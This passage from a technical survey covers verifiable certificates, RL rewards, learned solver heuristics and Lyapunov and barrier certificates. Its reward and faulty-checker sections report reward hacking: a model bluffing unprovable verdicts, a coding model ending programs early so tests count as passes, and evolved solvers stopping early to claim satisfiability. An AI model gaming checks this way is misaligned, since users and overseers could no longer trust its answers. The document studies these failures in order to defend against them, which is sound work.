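For many problems, no efficient algorithm finds certificates that a model could imitate. We can instead choose the certificate first and construct the input from it. Amit and colleagues give the example of prime numbers. The hard part of producing a Pratt certificate for a given prime p is factoring p − 1. To avoid this, we can multiply some primes together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime, repeating with different primes until it is. For example, 2⁵·3 + 1 = 97 is prime, and we already know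 the factorisation of 96.

However, the constructed inputs may not resemble the ones users will ask about. If we build p − 1 only from small primes, the model may learn only to try small factors. It would then fail on most large primes, because p − 1 usually has a large prime factor. Amit and colleagues warn that models may learn patterns in the construction, and recommend varying the generators and testing on inputs from other sources.

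### Rewards for claims that the checker can't confirm

In the divisor experiment, RLVF rewarded only valid proofs. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when the model also receives a reward for a claim that the checker can't confirm.

Their main task is to decide whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules written in the language Datalog. Suppose the facts are a and b, the rules are "c if a and b" and "d if c", and the goal is d. Then d follows, and the proof lists a, b, c and d with the reason for each. If the second rule is instead "d if e", then d does not follow. The certificate is then a closure, a list of everything that can be derived, which here is a, b and c. The checker confirms that the list contains the facts, that no rule adds anything to it, and that the goal is not on it.

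Both verdicts have certificates in Datalog, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately paid for one of them without proof. They wanted to imitate tests of computer code, where one failing input proves that a program is buggy, but no number of passed tests proves that it is correct. The reward was:

- 1 for "derivable" with a valid proof
- b for "derivable" without one
- r for "underivable" with a valid closure
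- 0 for "underivable" without one

If the goal is not derivable, the answer "derivable" is a bluff that always receives a reward of b. An honest attempt receives r only if the closure is valid, which happens with probability p. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group that contains both bluffs and honest attempts, it therefore favours honest attempts on average if pr > b.

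Training on derivable goals makes honesty harder to maintain, because "derivable" is the right answer there and the model may start to give it everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest exactly when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s·(W_o·c)/(W_t·b).

The remaining symbols have these meanings:

- **W_t and W_o** measure how undecided the model is. If h is its probability of answering "underivable" on an instance, then h(1 − h) is largest at h = 1/2 and zero when the model always gives the same verdict. W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over underivable instances, and W_o is the sum over derivable ones.
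- **p̃** is the average success rate of the model's closures on underivable instances, weighted by h(1 − h).
- **c** is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one, on average, on derivable instances.
- **s** measures how strongly training on a derivable instance changes the verdict on an underivable one, relative to the effect of training on another underivable instance.

At the start of training on the easier of two Datalog tasks, 1 + κ was about 3.7. It fell quickly as the model's confidence in its verdicts on derivable goals rose. In runs with pr/b slightly above 1, honesty therefore fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% at first, then recovered.

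Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simpler threshold, pr/b = 1, on Datalog, code and grade-school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. No run above the threshold collapsed, while most runs well below it did. Runs just below it could avoid collapse if the model learned to write valid closures quickly enough.

A control called the lottery tested whether the checker made this recovery possible. It gave a reward of r for an honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the initial p, whether or not the closure was valid. The expected reward was initially the same as with the checker, but writing better closures did not increase it. At pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending at 68–85%, while all four lottery runs ended at 0–1%. With the checker, the success rate of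 closures rose from 77% to 86–87%, which was enough to bring pr/b above 1.

In the runs that gave a reward of 1 for any valid certificate and 0 otherwise, the honesty rate stayed between 90% and 99.5%. This rate counts correct "underivable" verdicts even when the closure was invalid. The share of sampled closures that the checker accepted rose after this training from 77% to 86% on the easier task and from 66% to 77% on the harder one. A user who requires a valid certificate would therefore get fewer answers than the honesty rate suggests.

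### Problems where only one verdict has a certificate

If both possible answers to a problem have certificates, as with bipartite graphs, linear programs and primes, training can reward only valid certificates, so the model gets no reward for an answer it can't prove. Training can use the same reward for satisfiability, but the model then gets no reward for correctly classifying a formula as unsatisfiable if the refutation is too long to write.

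A failing input certifies that a program is buggy, but certifying that a program is correct requires a formal proof. Rewarding only failing inputs gives the model no incentive to answer "correct", because a false report of a bug is not penalized. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on buggy programs alone, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% before training to zero after 30 steps.

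Rewarding a verdict of "correct" without proof creates the opposite problem if the reward is too high. At pr/b = 0.95, the same model's detection rate for buggy programs fell from 66% to zero within 20 steps. If the reward is too low, the model reports too many bugs. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs. At pr/b = 2, they recognised 79% and 78%, about as many as before training, and still detected most bugs. The useful range may therefore be narrow, though these results come from single runs of models with fewer than four billion parameters.

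A simple alternative for a self-proving model is to treat "correct" without a proof as no answer. The model would report either a bug with a failing input or that it found no bug, and the user would rely only on the bug reports. The model's Verifiability could then be no higher than the share of programs that have bugs.

### Training on many kinds of problem

Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each problem. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) instead trained single models on up to 400 kinds of problem. Each kind has one program that generates instances and another that checks the model's output.

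Some of these programs check the model's solution, for example by testing a completed Sudoku against the rules or a path against the graph. Others, such as those for sorting, compute the answer and compare it with the model's, so they need a conventional program that already solves the problem. Several generators start from a solution and derive the problem from it. One hides cells of a completed Sudoku, and another differentiates a function and gives the model the derivative to integrate.

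Each kind of problem starts at its easiest level, and harder instances appear once the model gets at least 90% right at the current level. Starting with easy instances helps with the main weakness of RLVF, because the model is more likely to succeed sometimes. Adding harder ones prevents training from stalling after the model has mastered the easy ones.

To measure transfer, Zeng and colleagues held back 50 kinds of problem and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Models trained on more kinds consistently did better on the held-out problems. Training on all 400 kinds also raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 3.37 percentage points on six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. Continuing the model's original training used more than three times as much computation and raised the average by only 0.49 points.

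Another group did that continued training, so differences in method may explain part of the gap. With identical training settings, a model trained on the new problems scored about 2 points higher than one trained on a large set of mathematics questions. These benchmarks are evidence that reasoning skills transfer, but they don't test whether a model can write certificates for a new kind of problem.

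### How models exploit faulty checkers

An error in a checker is more dangerous during training than in ordinary use. For example, one LEDA checker accepted invented edges, so a model trained with that checker as the reward could earn the full reward by inventing edges.

An exploit that always works is a bluff that earns the full reward, so b = r. Honest attempts earn pr on average, which cannot exceed r because p is at most 1. Once the model finds such an exploit, even a rare one, training can therefore make it the model's main strategy.

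Such exploits have occurred in practice, including when automated tests served as the reward. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving variants of it, on a faulty sorting program. Their test checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model being trained on coding tasks had learned to end the program before all the tests had run, which the grading system counted as a pass.

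Measuring a checker's error rate before training is not enough to rule out the model learning to produce wrong answers that pass. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a theoretical model of GRPO in which a noisy verifier makes the trained model worse only if it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Most checkers easily avoid this on ordinary outputs. But the experiments behind that theory keep the error rates fixed, whereas training can steer a model towards the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

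Training needs the stronger guarantee of soundness, which holds against every prover, so a checker with zero soundness error leaves no exploit to find. A small error is also tolerable if the checker uses fresh randomness each time. If a model submits a billion wrong matrix products and Freivalds' test runs twenty times on each, up to about a thousand may pass, but no wrong product passes often enough to be worth learning. If the test always reused the same random vectors, the model could learn to beat it.

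The guarantee does not cover errors in the trusted base. Zeng and colleagues tried using language models to create new kinds of problem, but found it hard to get verifiers that were robust to varied outputs, so they built all 400 kinds by hand. Formally verifying the checker removes many bugs in its code. Running a second, independently written checker on some of the accepted outputs during training also helps, because growing disagreement between the two may be the first sign that the model is exploiting an error.

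## Learned heuristics inside solvers that certify their answers

A solver makes many choices that affect its running time but not the validity of its steps, such as which variable to try next and when to restart the search. A learned model can make these choices while the solver writes the proof. A bad model slows the solver down, but it can't make a sound checker accept a wrong answer.

### One branching decision

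The four clauses over a and b from the earlier example contradict each other. So do the eight clauses over p, q and r, one for each pattern of signs, from "p or q or r" to "not p or not q or not r". If a formula contains both groups, a solver can refute it using either one.

If a model ranks a first, the solver writes the same two-line proof as before: "a" and the empty clause.

A worse model ranks p first and q second. The solver sets both to false. Two clauses then require opposite values of r, so it learns "p or q". It keeps p false, which forces q to be true. The values of r conflict again, and it learns "p". With p true, it sets q to false and learns "q". The last conflict gives the empty clause. This proof has four lines: "p or q", "p", "q" and the empty clause.

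Both proofs pass the RUP test line by line. To test "p or q", the checker assumes that p and q are false and finds the same conflict over r. The model's ranking doesn't appear in the file. Proofs from any other sequence of choices also pass, because the solver uses each choice only as an assumption. When some assumptions lead to a conflict, the solver learns a clause that rules out all of them being true together. This clause follows from the formula, regardless of why the solver tried those assumptions.

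### The premises of the argument

The first premise is that the solver acts on every suggestion through a rule that the proof format can justify. Choosing a variable always meets this condition, but adding a suggested lemma may not. If the model proposes "p" at the start, the test fails because assuming p false leaves no clause with a single literal. The clause does follow from the formula, but the checker can accept it only after "p or q" has been added to the proof. The solver can discard the lemma and lose only the time spent on one failed test.

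Advice to skip part of the search is worse, because it can leave a gap in the proof. If the model predicts that the case "p is true" contains no solution and the solver skips it, the log goes from "p" to the empty clause without the steps in between, and the checker rejects the proof. The rejection leaves the user without an answer but protects them from a wrong one.

The second premise is that the checker shares no code with the solver. Philipp found that DRAT-trim reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it takes "−010" to mean "not x₈" instead of "not x₁₀". Given a satisfiable file with the clauses "x₈" and "−010", it treats them as contradictory and accepts a one-line refutation. A solver with the same parser would make the same mistake, and DRAT-trim would accept its wrong answer.

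The checker must also read the user's original problem, not the solver's version of it. Sundance, a recent solver for program verification, ignored commands that withdraw assumptions, so it reported a contradiction with a withdrawn assumption and wrote a valid proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted this proof because it correctly refuted the solver's version of the problem.

### NeuroSAT, NeuroCore and learned branching

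NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, could solve only toy problems by itself. But *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018) also trained it on formulas with a small unsatisfiable core, a subset of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together. The network's internal state separated the literals in the core from the others 98% of the time. A solver given the core can avoid irrelevant variables.

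*Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (Selsam and Bjørner, 2019) introduced a branching heuristic called NeuroCore. Conflict-driven solvers usually keep an activity score for each variable and branch on the variable with the highest score. NeuroCore periodically replaces these scores with a network's estimate of how likely each variable is to be in an unsatisfiable core. On the 2018 SAT Competition problems, with the usual limit of 5,000 seconds, MiniSat solved 10% more problems with NeuroCore than without it, Glucose 11% more, and Z3 6% more.

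Running the network takes time that the solver could spend searching. A successor, *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026), runs its network once before the search and reuses the scores throughout.

Learned heuristics can also choose which variable to branch on in integer programming. When a solver's relaxed solution gives a whole-number variable x the value 2.5, the solver splits the problem into the cases x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3. As in SAT, the choice of variable is safe, because no whole-number solution is lost whichever fractional variable the solver picks. A rule called "strong branching" tries out many candidates and produces small search trees, but it is slow. In 2019 Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a graph neural network to imitate it, and the network beat the default branching rule of the solver SCIP on several families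 of large problems. However, most integer-programming solvers use rounded arithmetic and log no proof, so the user still has to trust the solver.

### Language models that write solver code

A language model is far too slow to consult at every branching decision, but it can write the heuristic as code, which runs at the solver's full speed. Early attempts had to be limited to short pieces of code. *AutoSAT* (2024) reports that language models prompted for a complete solver returned less than 1,000 tokens of code, while even a minimal conflict-driven solver has more than 5,000. AutoSAT therefore used models to rewrite individual heuristics. In the journal version, Sun and co-workers report that the resulting solver beat MiniSat, including versions with tuned parameters, on 12 of 19 datasets, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4.

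Most later results use PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) improved Z3's PAR-2 score by 11%. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver with seven replaceable functions, which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote separately for each of 11 problem families. One new function raised activity scores more for conflicts deep in the search. Another restarted the search when recent conflicts looked harder than the long-run average.

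The rewritten solver's PAR-2 score was over 40% better than the unmodified solver's, and on average more than 30% better than Kissat's and CaDiCaL's. The comparison with these off-the-shelf solvers favours the rewritten solver, because it was specialised to each problem family. It came first on 8 of the 11 families when the parameters of Kissat and CaDiCaL were tuned to the same families. Tuned Kissat was far better on one family, mostly because the tuning switched off two preprocessing steps that the language model couldn't control.

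SATLUTION goes further and edits the solver's whole program. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave it five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes and another made them, and 800 processor nodes then tested the new version on 400 problems from the same competition.

The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 competition problems, which SATLUTION had not used. The official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same hardware. If Yu and colleagues picked the three versions by their 2025 scores, part of their lead is luck. They also call the 2025 winners human-designed, but the first-placed solver may have had similar automated help. Its description, which the blogger 海阔凭鱼跃越 (2025) reposted in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*,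 credits its changes to many rounds of automated improvement and cites AutoSAT.

AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers are now common enough that the SAT Competition has separate sub-tracks for them. These entries must follow the same certificate rules as the others, but they can't win the regular prizes. Solvers for richer logics have followed, and *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes one with no human-written code.

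### What proof checking caught in evolved solvers

A model that edits the solver can break the first premise, because it can change the code that derives clauses and writes the proof. Trust in the answer then depends entirely on the checker.

SATLUTION tested each new version in two stages. The first compiled it and ran it on 115 easy formulas. The second ran it on competition problems with known answers, substituted every claimed assignment into its formula and passed every refutation to an external DRAT checker. In total, 4 versions failed these correctness tests, 11 crashed on some of the problems and 9 were much slower. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the 4 failures were due to invalid proofs rather than other wrong results.

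Their early trials went worse, when the models had no fixed written rules such as a ban on stopping early with a guess. Of 20 cycles, 7 failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. Some edits made the solver stop early and declare a formula satisfiable because it looked satisfiable. Others accidentally weakened the proofs. Both kinds of edit can score as improvements on a test that measures only speed, but checking the assignments and proofs exposed them.

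No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. This is good evidence that the code is correct, but a version could still be wrong on a new formula, so a user should check each answer's certificate.

The choice of checker matters more when a model is optimising against it. Philipp found that lrat-check, an unverified checker distributed with DRAT-trim, accepts the empty clause with no supporting hints. If lrat-check were the only test of refutations, a solver could answer "unsatisfiable" to every formula and score perfectly on speed.

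### Shortcuts with witnesses for Horn clauses

Models can also contribute more than a ranking or a heuristic. Constrained Horn clauses are rules of the form "if these states are reachable and this condition holds, then that state is reachable". Verification tools translate programs into such rules to check whether a program can reach a state that violates its specification. If it cannot, the certificate is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true under every rule and excludes the bad states. If it can, the certificate is a derivation, the series of rule applications that leads to the bad state.

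Derivations can be very long. *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a loop with three counters, p, i and x, which all start at 0. Each pass adds 1 to i and p, and p returns to 0 on reaching 1,000. If p was below 500 at the start of the pass, x rises by 2. The program fails if p = 0 and i = x > 0. This first happens after 1,000 passes, when i and x are both 1,000, and a solver that works one pass at a time has to go through all 1,000.

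Jiang's system, HornCraft, uses a language model to generate shortcuts. One shortcut is that if p is between 0 and 498, two passes increase p by 2, i by 2 and x by 4. The model also supplies a witness, which is the state after the first pass, (p + 1, i + 1, x + 2). The solver substitutes this state into the rules and confirms that each half is a legal pass. Without the witness, the solver would have to prove that a suitable middle state exists for every start and end, which is generally harder.

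If the model had written 499 instead of 498, the check would fail. When p starts at 499, the second pass begins at 500 and leaves x unchanged, so x rises by only 2. The solver returns this counterexample to the model, which can then correct its proposal.

Certified shortcuts can justify longer ones. Two 2-pass shortcuts combine into a 4-pass shortcut, and repeated doubling produces shortcuts of up to 256 passes. Since 500 = 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 4, six shortcuts cover the first 500 passes. The second 500 work the same way, and the final derivation has two steps. A shortcut may omit some possible runs, but it can't add an impossible one. HornCraft also prompts the model for invariants, in case the bad state is unreachable, and the solver discards any part of an invariant that some rule fails to preserve.

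Jiang tested HornCraft with GPT-5.6 Sol on 260 competition problems that Spacer, the Horn-clause solver inside Z3, could not solve in 30 minutes. HornCraft solved 228 of them within the same time limit and 202 without shortcuts, so most of the gain over Spacer came from the model's other contributions. The shortcuts helped mainly in proving programs unsafe, which HornCraft did for 42 programs with them and 22 without. This gain came only from problems in which each rule depends on at most one earlier state. On the other problems, HornCraft proved 4 programs unsafe with shortcuts and 5 without.

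These results come from single runs on problems chosen because Spacer failed on them, so they don't show how HornCraft compares with other solvers in general. But the certificates are useful beyond the score. The competition had labelled one problem safe based on one solver's answer, and HornCraft produced a derivation showing that it is unsafe.

HornCraft only partly meets the second premise. Z3 checks the model's proposals and also supplies Spacer, so one bug could affect both the search and the check. Philipp found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from Z3, though only for finite sets or under non-default settings. For an unsafe program, a separate program could replace Z3's check by expanding the shortcuts and checking each original rule application with plain arithmetic. In a 20-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, HornCraft's 82 proof steps stand for 2,097,153 rule applications, which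 an ordinary program could still check.

### Comparison with a model that writes the whole certificate

The biggest difference is how much the model has to write. NeuroCore's network outputs one score per variable, while the solver's proof may fill gigabytes. Solvers in the PB26 competition generated more than 5 terabytes of proofs. HornCraft's model wrote a median of 4,500 tokens per problem on the simpler set and 21,300 on the harder one, including its reasoning. Even 21,300 tokens would be too few to list two million rule applications.

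A guided solver also tolerates mistakes better, because a wrong shortcut or lemma fails alone and the search continues.

Speed depends on how often the solver calls the model. Sun and colleagues used the model only to develop the heuristic. Each call took about 20 seconds, but the finished solver makes none. HornCraft calls its model during the search, and those calls took up about 86% of the running time on a typical problem. Its median time on solved problems was still under two minutes for the simpler set and about six and a half minutes for the harder one.

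Learned guidance can't overcome the limits of the solver's proof rules, such as the limits that make pigeonhole refutations long. A model that writes its own proof can introduce the new variables that a short refutation needs. A solver could get the same benefit if it accepted definitions of these variables from a model and logged them as RAT steps.

If the solver runs out of time, the user has no certificate. The clauses in an unfinished RUP proof all follow from the formula, but without the empty clause they don't show that it is unsatisfiable. A later run can still start from them, just as HornCraft can reuse certified shortcuts. A model asked directly could offer a guess instead, but the user couldn't check a guess of "unsatisfiable". A timeout counts as a failure when measuring Verifiability, so faster heuristics can raise a system's Verifiability without any change to its checker.

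## Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Certificates also exist for systems whose state changes continuously, such as drones, power grids and walking robots, and they play the same role there as invariants do for programs. A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles down, and a barrier certificate proves that it never enters a dangerous state.

### Stability, safety and their inequalities

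A dynamical system is a rule for how a state z, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, changes over time. In continuous time, the rule is a differential equation z′ = f(z), where z′ is the rate of change of z. In discrete time, the rule gives the next state F(z). A trajectory is the path the system follows from one starting state.

Suppose f(0) = 0, so that a system at the origin stays there. The origin is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it remain as close as we like. It is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories also converge to it, and globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory does.

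A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, much like an energy. It must satisfy two conditions:

- V(0) = 0, and V(z) > 0 everywhere else.
- V′(z) ≤ 0, where V′ = ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory.

These conditions prove stability. If V′ is strictly negative away from the origin, they prove asymptotic stability. To prove global asymptotic stability, V must also grow without limit as the state moves away from the origin in any direction.

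Take the system x′ = −x + y, y′ = −x − y and let V = x² + y². Then

V′ = 2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2(x² + y²).

The derivative V′ = −2V is negative except at the origin, so every trajectory converges to the origin. We can also tell, without solving the system's equations, that V shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t).

A barrier certificate B concerns a set of initial states and a set of unsafe ones. In continuous time it must satisfy three conditions:

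- B ≤ 0 on every initial state.
- B > 0 on every unsafe state.
- B′ < 0 wherever B = 0.

A trajectory would have to cross the boundary B = 0 from the negative side to become unsafe, and the third condition rules that out. In the same system, suppose the initial states are the disc of radius 1 around the origin and the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 2. Then B = x² + y² − 2 is a barrier certificate, because it is at most −1 on the disc and at least 2 on the unsafe states, and B′ = −4 on the boundary. In discrete time, one can replace the third condition with B(F(z)) ≤ 0 whenever B(z) ≤ 0, which makes B ≤ 0 an invariant.

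### Short formulas without a general method

These inequalities cover infinitely many trajectories, while a simulation follows one at a time. A certificate's formula often fits on one line, so length is rarely an obstacle for a language model, but finding the formula is hard. Theorems guarantee that large classes of stable systems have Lyapunov functions, but they don't provide a formula.

Even a simple polynomial system may need a Lyapunov function that is not a polynomial. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) discusses the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y. Every trajectory converges to the origin, but some travel far away first. The trajectory that starts at (1, k) passes through (e^(k−1)/k, 1), which is roughly (810, 1) when k = 10. A Lyapunov function V must decrease along every trajectory, so it would have to be lower at the second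 point than at the first. This is impossible for large k if V is a polynomial that grows with x. The function V = log(1 + x²) + y² works because the logarithm grows so slowly. On a bounded region, polynomials suffice for every polynomial system that converges exponentially fast near the origin, by a theorem of Matthew Peet's cited in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013).

Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) show in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for all polynomial systems. This holds even if every term has degree 3, provided the number of variables is large enough. For systems whose terms all have the same degree, a search eventually recognises the stable ones, because each has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials of a known form, and an algorithm can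 test, degree by degree, whether such a function exists.

So no computable formula bounds the degree the search must reach, because otherwise the search could stop at that degree and answer "not stable". It also follows that no sound certificate format covers every system that lacks this stability, just as none covers every program that runs forever. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, had already proved a similar result for ordinary stability, and credits it to ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

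### Sums of squares and rounding

The checker still has to confirm an inequality at infinitely many states. For polynomials, the oldest way is to write the expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. In the logarithm example,

−(1 + x²)V′ = x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²,

and anyone can check this by expanding both sides. The right side is zero only at the origin, so V′ is negative everywhere else.

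To write a polynomial p as a sum of squares, we list suitable monomials in a vector v and look for a symmetric matrix Q with p = vᵀQv and no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming to matrices, can find Q and the coefficients of V together. But its solvers round their arithmetic, so vᵀQv only approximately equals p.

Rounding Q to exact fractions can fail. Let p = x⁴ − 2x²y² + y⁴ and v = (x², xy, y²). Every matrix that reproduces p exactly has the form

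| | x² | xy | y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x²** | 1 | 0 | −a |
| **xy** | 0 | 2a − 2 | 0 |
| **y²** | −a | 0 | 1 |

The middle entry requires a ≥ 1 and the corners require a ≤ 1, so only a = 1 is valid. A numerical solver may return 0.9999999 or 1.0000001, but neither proves the claim because each violates one of the constraints. We can guess the exact value here, but in general it may not be a simple fraction.

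*Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) describes the standard repair, which is to round Q's entries to fractions and then project the result onto the matrices that reproduce p exactly. This succeeds if Q's smallest eigenvalue is large enough compared with the errors that the correction can't make it negative. Otherwise, one can set aside a small sum of squares before solving, to absorb the errors later, or first work out which eigenvalues must be zero. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) surveys these and other methods.

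Sums of squares are also limited because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, and because the matrix Q grows quickly. For a general polynomial of degree 8 in ten variables, Q has 1,001 rows.

### SMT solvers, δ-satisfiability and Lean

SMT solvers extend SAT solvers to arithmetic and other theories. To check that V′ < 0, we ask the solver for a state with V′ ≥ 0. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds. If it finds one, a model can use this counterexample to improve V.

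Sines and exponentials are harder, and many researchers use the solver dReal for them. It uses interval arithmetic to bound expressions over small boxes. Its guarantee comes from *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012). The solver returns either "unsatisfiable", which is exact, or "δ-satisfiable", which means only that the query has a solution once its inequalities are loosened by up to δ.

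Suppose we check the first example on the unit disc with δ = 0.001. No state other than the origin satisfies the original query, −2(x² + y²) ≥ 0. The loosened query is −2(x² + y²) ≥ −0.001, which is true within about 0.022 of the origin. The solver may therefore return "δ-satisfiable" for a valid Lyapunov function. It may also return this for an invalid candidate, so we can't tell from this answer whether the function is valid. A smaller δ doesn't remove the problem, because V′ is always zero at the equilibrium.

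A common workaround is to exclude a small ball around the origin. With a radius of 0.1, V′ is at most −0.02 on the rest of the disc, and the solver can prove this bound. However, the proof no longer shows that trajectories converge to the origin. Another shortcut is to replace sin x with a polynomial such as x − x³/6. At x = 2.5 that polynomial is −0.10, while sin x is 0.60, so the proof may not apply to the original system unless it accounts for the error.

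Lean needs neither shortcut, because its proofs can cover the exact statement, including the origin and unbounded regions. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) formally proves Lyapunov's theorem for continuous, discrete and mixed systems. But a person or a model has to prove each inequality, which can take many minutes, while an SMT solver takes seconds.

### From neural networks to symbolic formulas

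Early learned certificates were neural networks. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), a learner trains a controller and a network V together, and the solver dReal searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. The learner adds these states to its training data and retrains until dReal proves that no violations remain. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar loop but also adds random points near each counterexample. The resulting V is a large formula, and checking it can take too long even with four to six variables.

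In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) instead trained a transformer to write V as an ordinary formula. They generated the training data by choosing V first and then building a system that has V as a Lyapunov function. The simplest choice is f = −∇V, but then finding V only requires integrating −f. They therefore multiplied the components of −∇V by random nonnegative functions and added random vectors perpendicular to ∇V, which don't affect V′. The first example has this form, since (−x + y, −x − y) is −½∇V plus (y, −x), which is perpendicular to ∇V = (2x, 2y).

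The transformer seems to have learned more than how to undo this construction, since it also found Lyapunov functions for 73% of polynomial systems that were generated at random and then solved. Adding 300 solved examples of an easier task to the million training examples raised the share to 83%.

Alfarano and his coauthors' best models found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% to 12.7% of new random systems, depending on the type of system, while the best existing tool managed 2.1% to 4.3%. Many of the remaining systems may be unstable, so nobody knows how many stable systems the models missed. When given Lyapunov functions that were correct by construction, the SMT checker timed out after ten minutes on 17.4% and the sum-of-squares checker on 10.4%, but neither rejected any as wrong.

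Choosing numerical coefficients was a weak point of this approach. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a model with two billion parameters to choose only the terms of V, such as x², xy and y², and a convex program to set the coefficients. This system found acceptable functions for 326 of 600 synthetic systems and 92 of 109 systems from the control literature. The 2024 transformer found them for 141 of the 600 synthetic systems, and for 263 when the same convex program recalculated the coefficients in its functions.

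In one case, a published Lyapunov function with eight terms gave way to V = x² + xy + y². The system is x′ = y, y′ = −x + x³/3 − y, and

V′ = −[(1 − x²/3)x² + (1 − 2x²/3)xy + y²].

For a fixed coefficient pair, the bracket is positive if (1 − 2x²/3)² < 4(1 − x²/3), which simplifies to x⁴ < 27/4. The claim covers states with x² + y² ≤ 2.2, so x⁴ is at most 4.84 and the condition holds. Some of the accepted functions lack such a proof, because Fu and colleagues' test combines formal checks with numerical sampling.

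Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) brought general-purpose language models to this area with *BarrierBench*, a set of 100 safety problems. In 68 of them, the model also had to design the controller. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 problems with a single prompt per problem. It solved 90 when given similar solved examples, counterexamples from SMT solvers and repeated attempts, and the same help raised GPT-4o's total from 17 to 46. Some of the checking used polynomial approximations of functions such as sine.

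### LLM2Cert

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines SMT solvers with Lean and keeps the original conditions throughout. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes a certificate and, where needed, a controller. The system turns the proposal into obligations, the inequalities that the relevant theorem requires. Random sampling first discards proposals with obvious violations. Each obligation then goes to SMT solvers or directly to Lean, and any that the solvers don't settle also go to Lean. The model writes the Lean proofs but can't change the statements.

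Their main example is the system

x′ = y + u, y′ = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v,

with controls u and v between −1 and 1. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed u = −x/(1 + x²), v = −y/(1 + y²) and the barrier W = 1 − x² − y². Cao and colleagues reverse the signs used above, so W must be nonnegative on initial states and negative on unsafe ones. There are four obligations:

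1. The controls stay within their limits. This holds because |x|/(1 + x²) is never more than 1/2.
2. W ≥ 0 on the initial states, where it is in fact at least 0.64.
3. W < 0 on the unsafe states, which are all more than 1.8 from the origin.
4. W′ > 0 wherever W = 0, which is the unit circle.

SMT solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices don't support. dReal requires bounds on the variables, and the problem gives none. A fourth solver, cvc5, ran out of time after 30 seconds, so the obligation went to Lean. The first two proofs failed on a wrong lemma name and a misused argument, and the third passed. It rests on the identity

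W′ = 2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) − (1.4 − 0.2x²)xy + 0.4(1 + cos x)y².

On the unit circle, the first two terms sum to at least x² + y² = 1. The third term is at least −0.7 because |xy| is at most 1/2, and the last term is never negative, so W′ ≥ 0.3.

The example is weaker evidence against SMT than it seems. Both variables lie between −1 and 1 on the unit circle, so the query could have included those bounds. With a margin of 0.3 and a δ of 0.001, dReal might well have proved the claim.

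Cao and colleagues tested the system on DynaCertBench, their collection of 105 problems. Of these, 80 come from the literature, 11 extend published systems and 14 are new.

| Configuration | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | Total (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal without feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

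The full system verified 81 of 105, or 77.1%, which is 17.1 percentage points more than single proposals. The figure for single proposals comes from the same run and includes only the successes that needed no feedback.

Cao and colleagues reran SMT and Lean separately on the 81 successful certificates. SMT alone proved 59, and the 22 it could not prove were all for non-polynomial systems. Raising the time limit per obligation from 30 to 900 seconds added only one certificate. Lean alone proved 64. SMT took an average of 3.7 seconds on the certificates it proved, while Lean took an average of 579 seconds on those it proved. The combination of SMT and Lean necessarily covers all 81, because it had already verified them.

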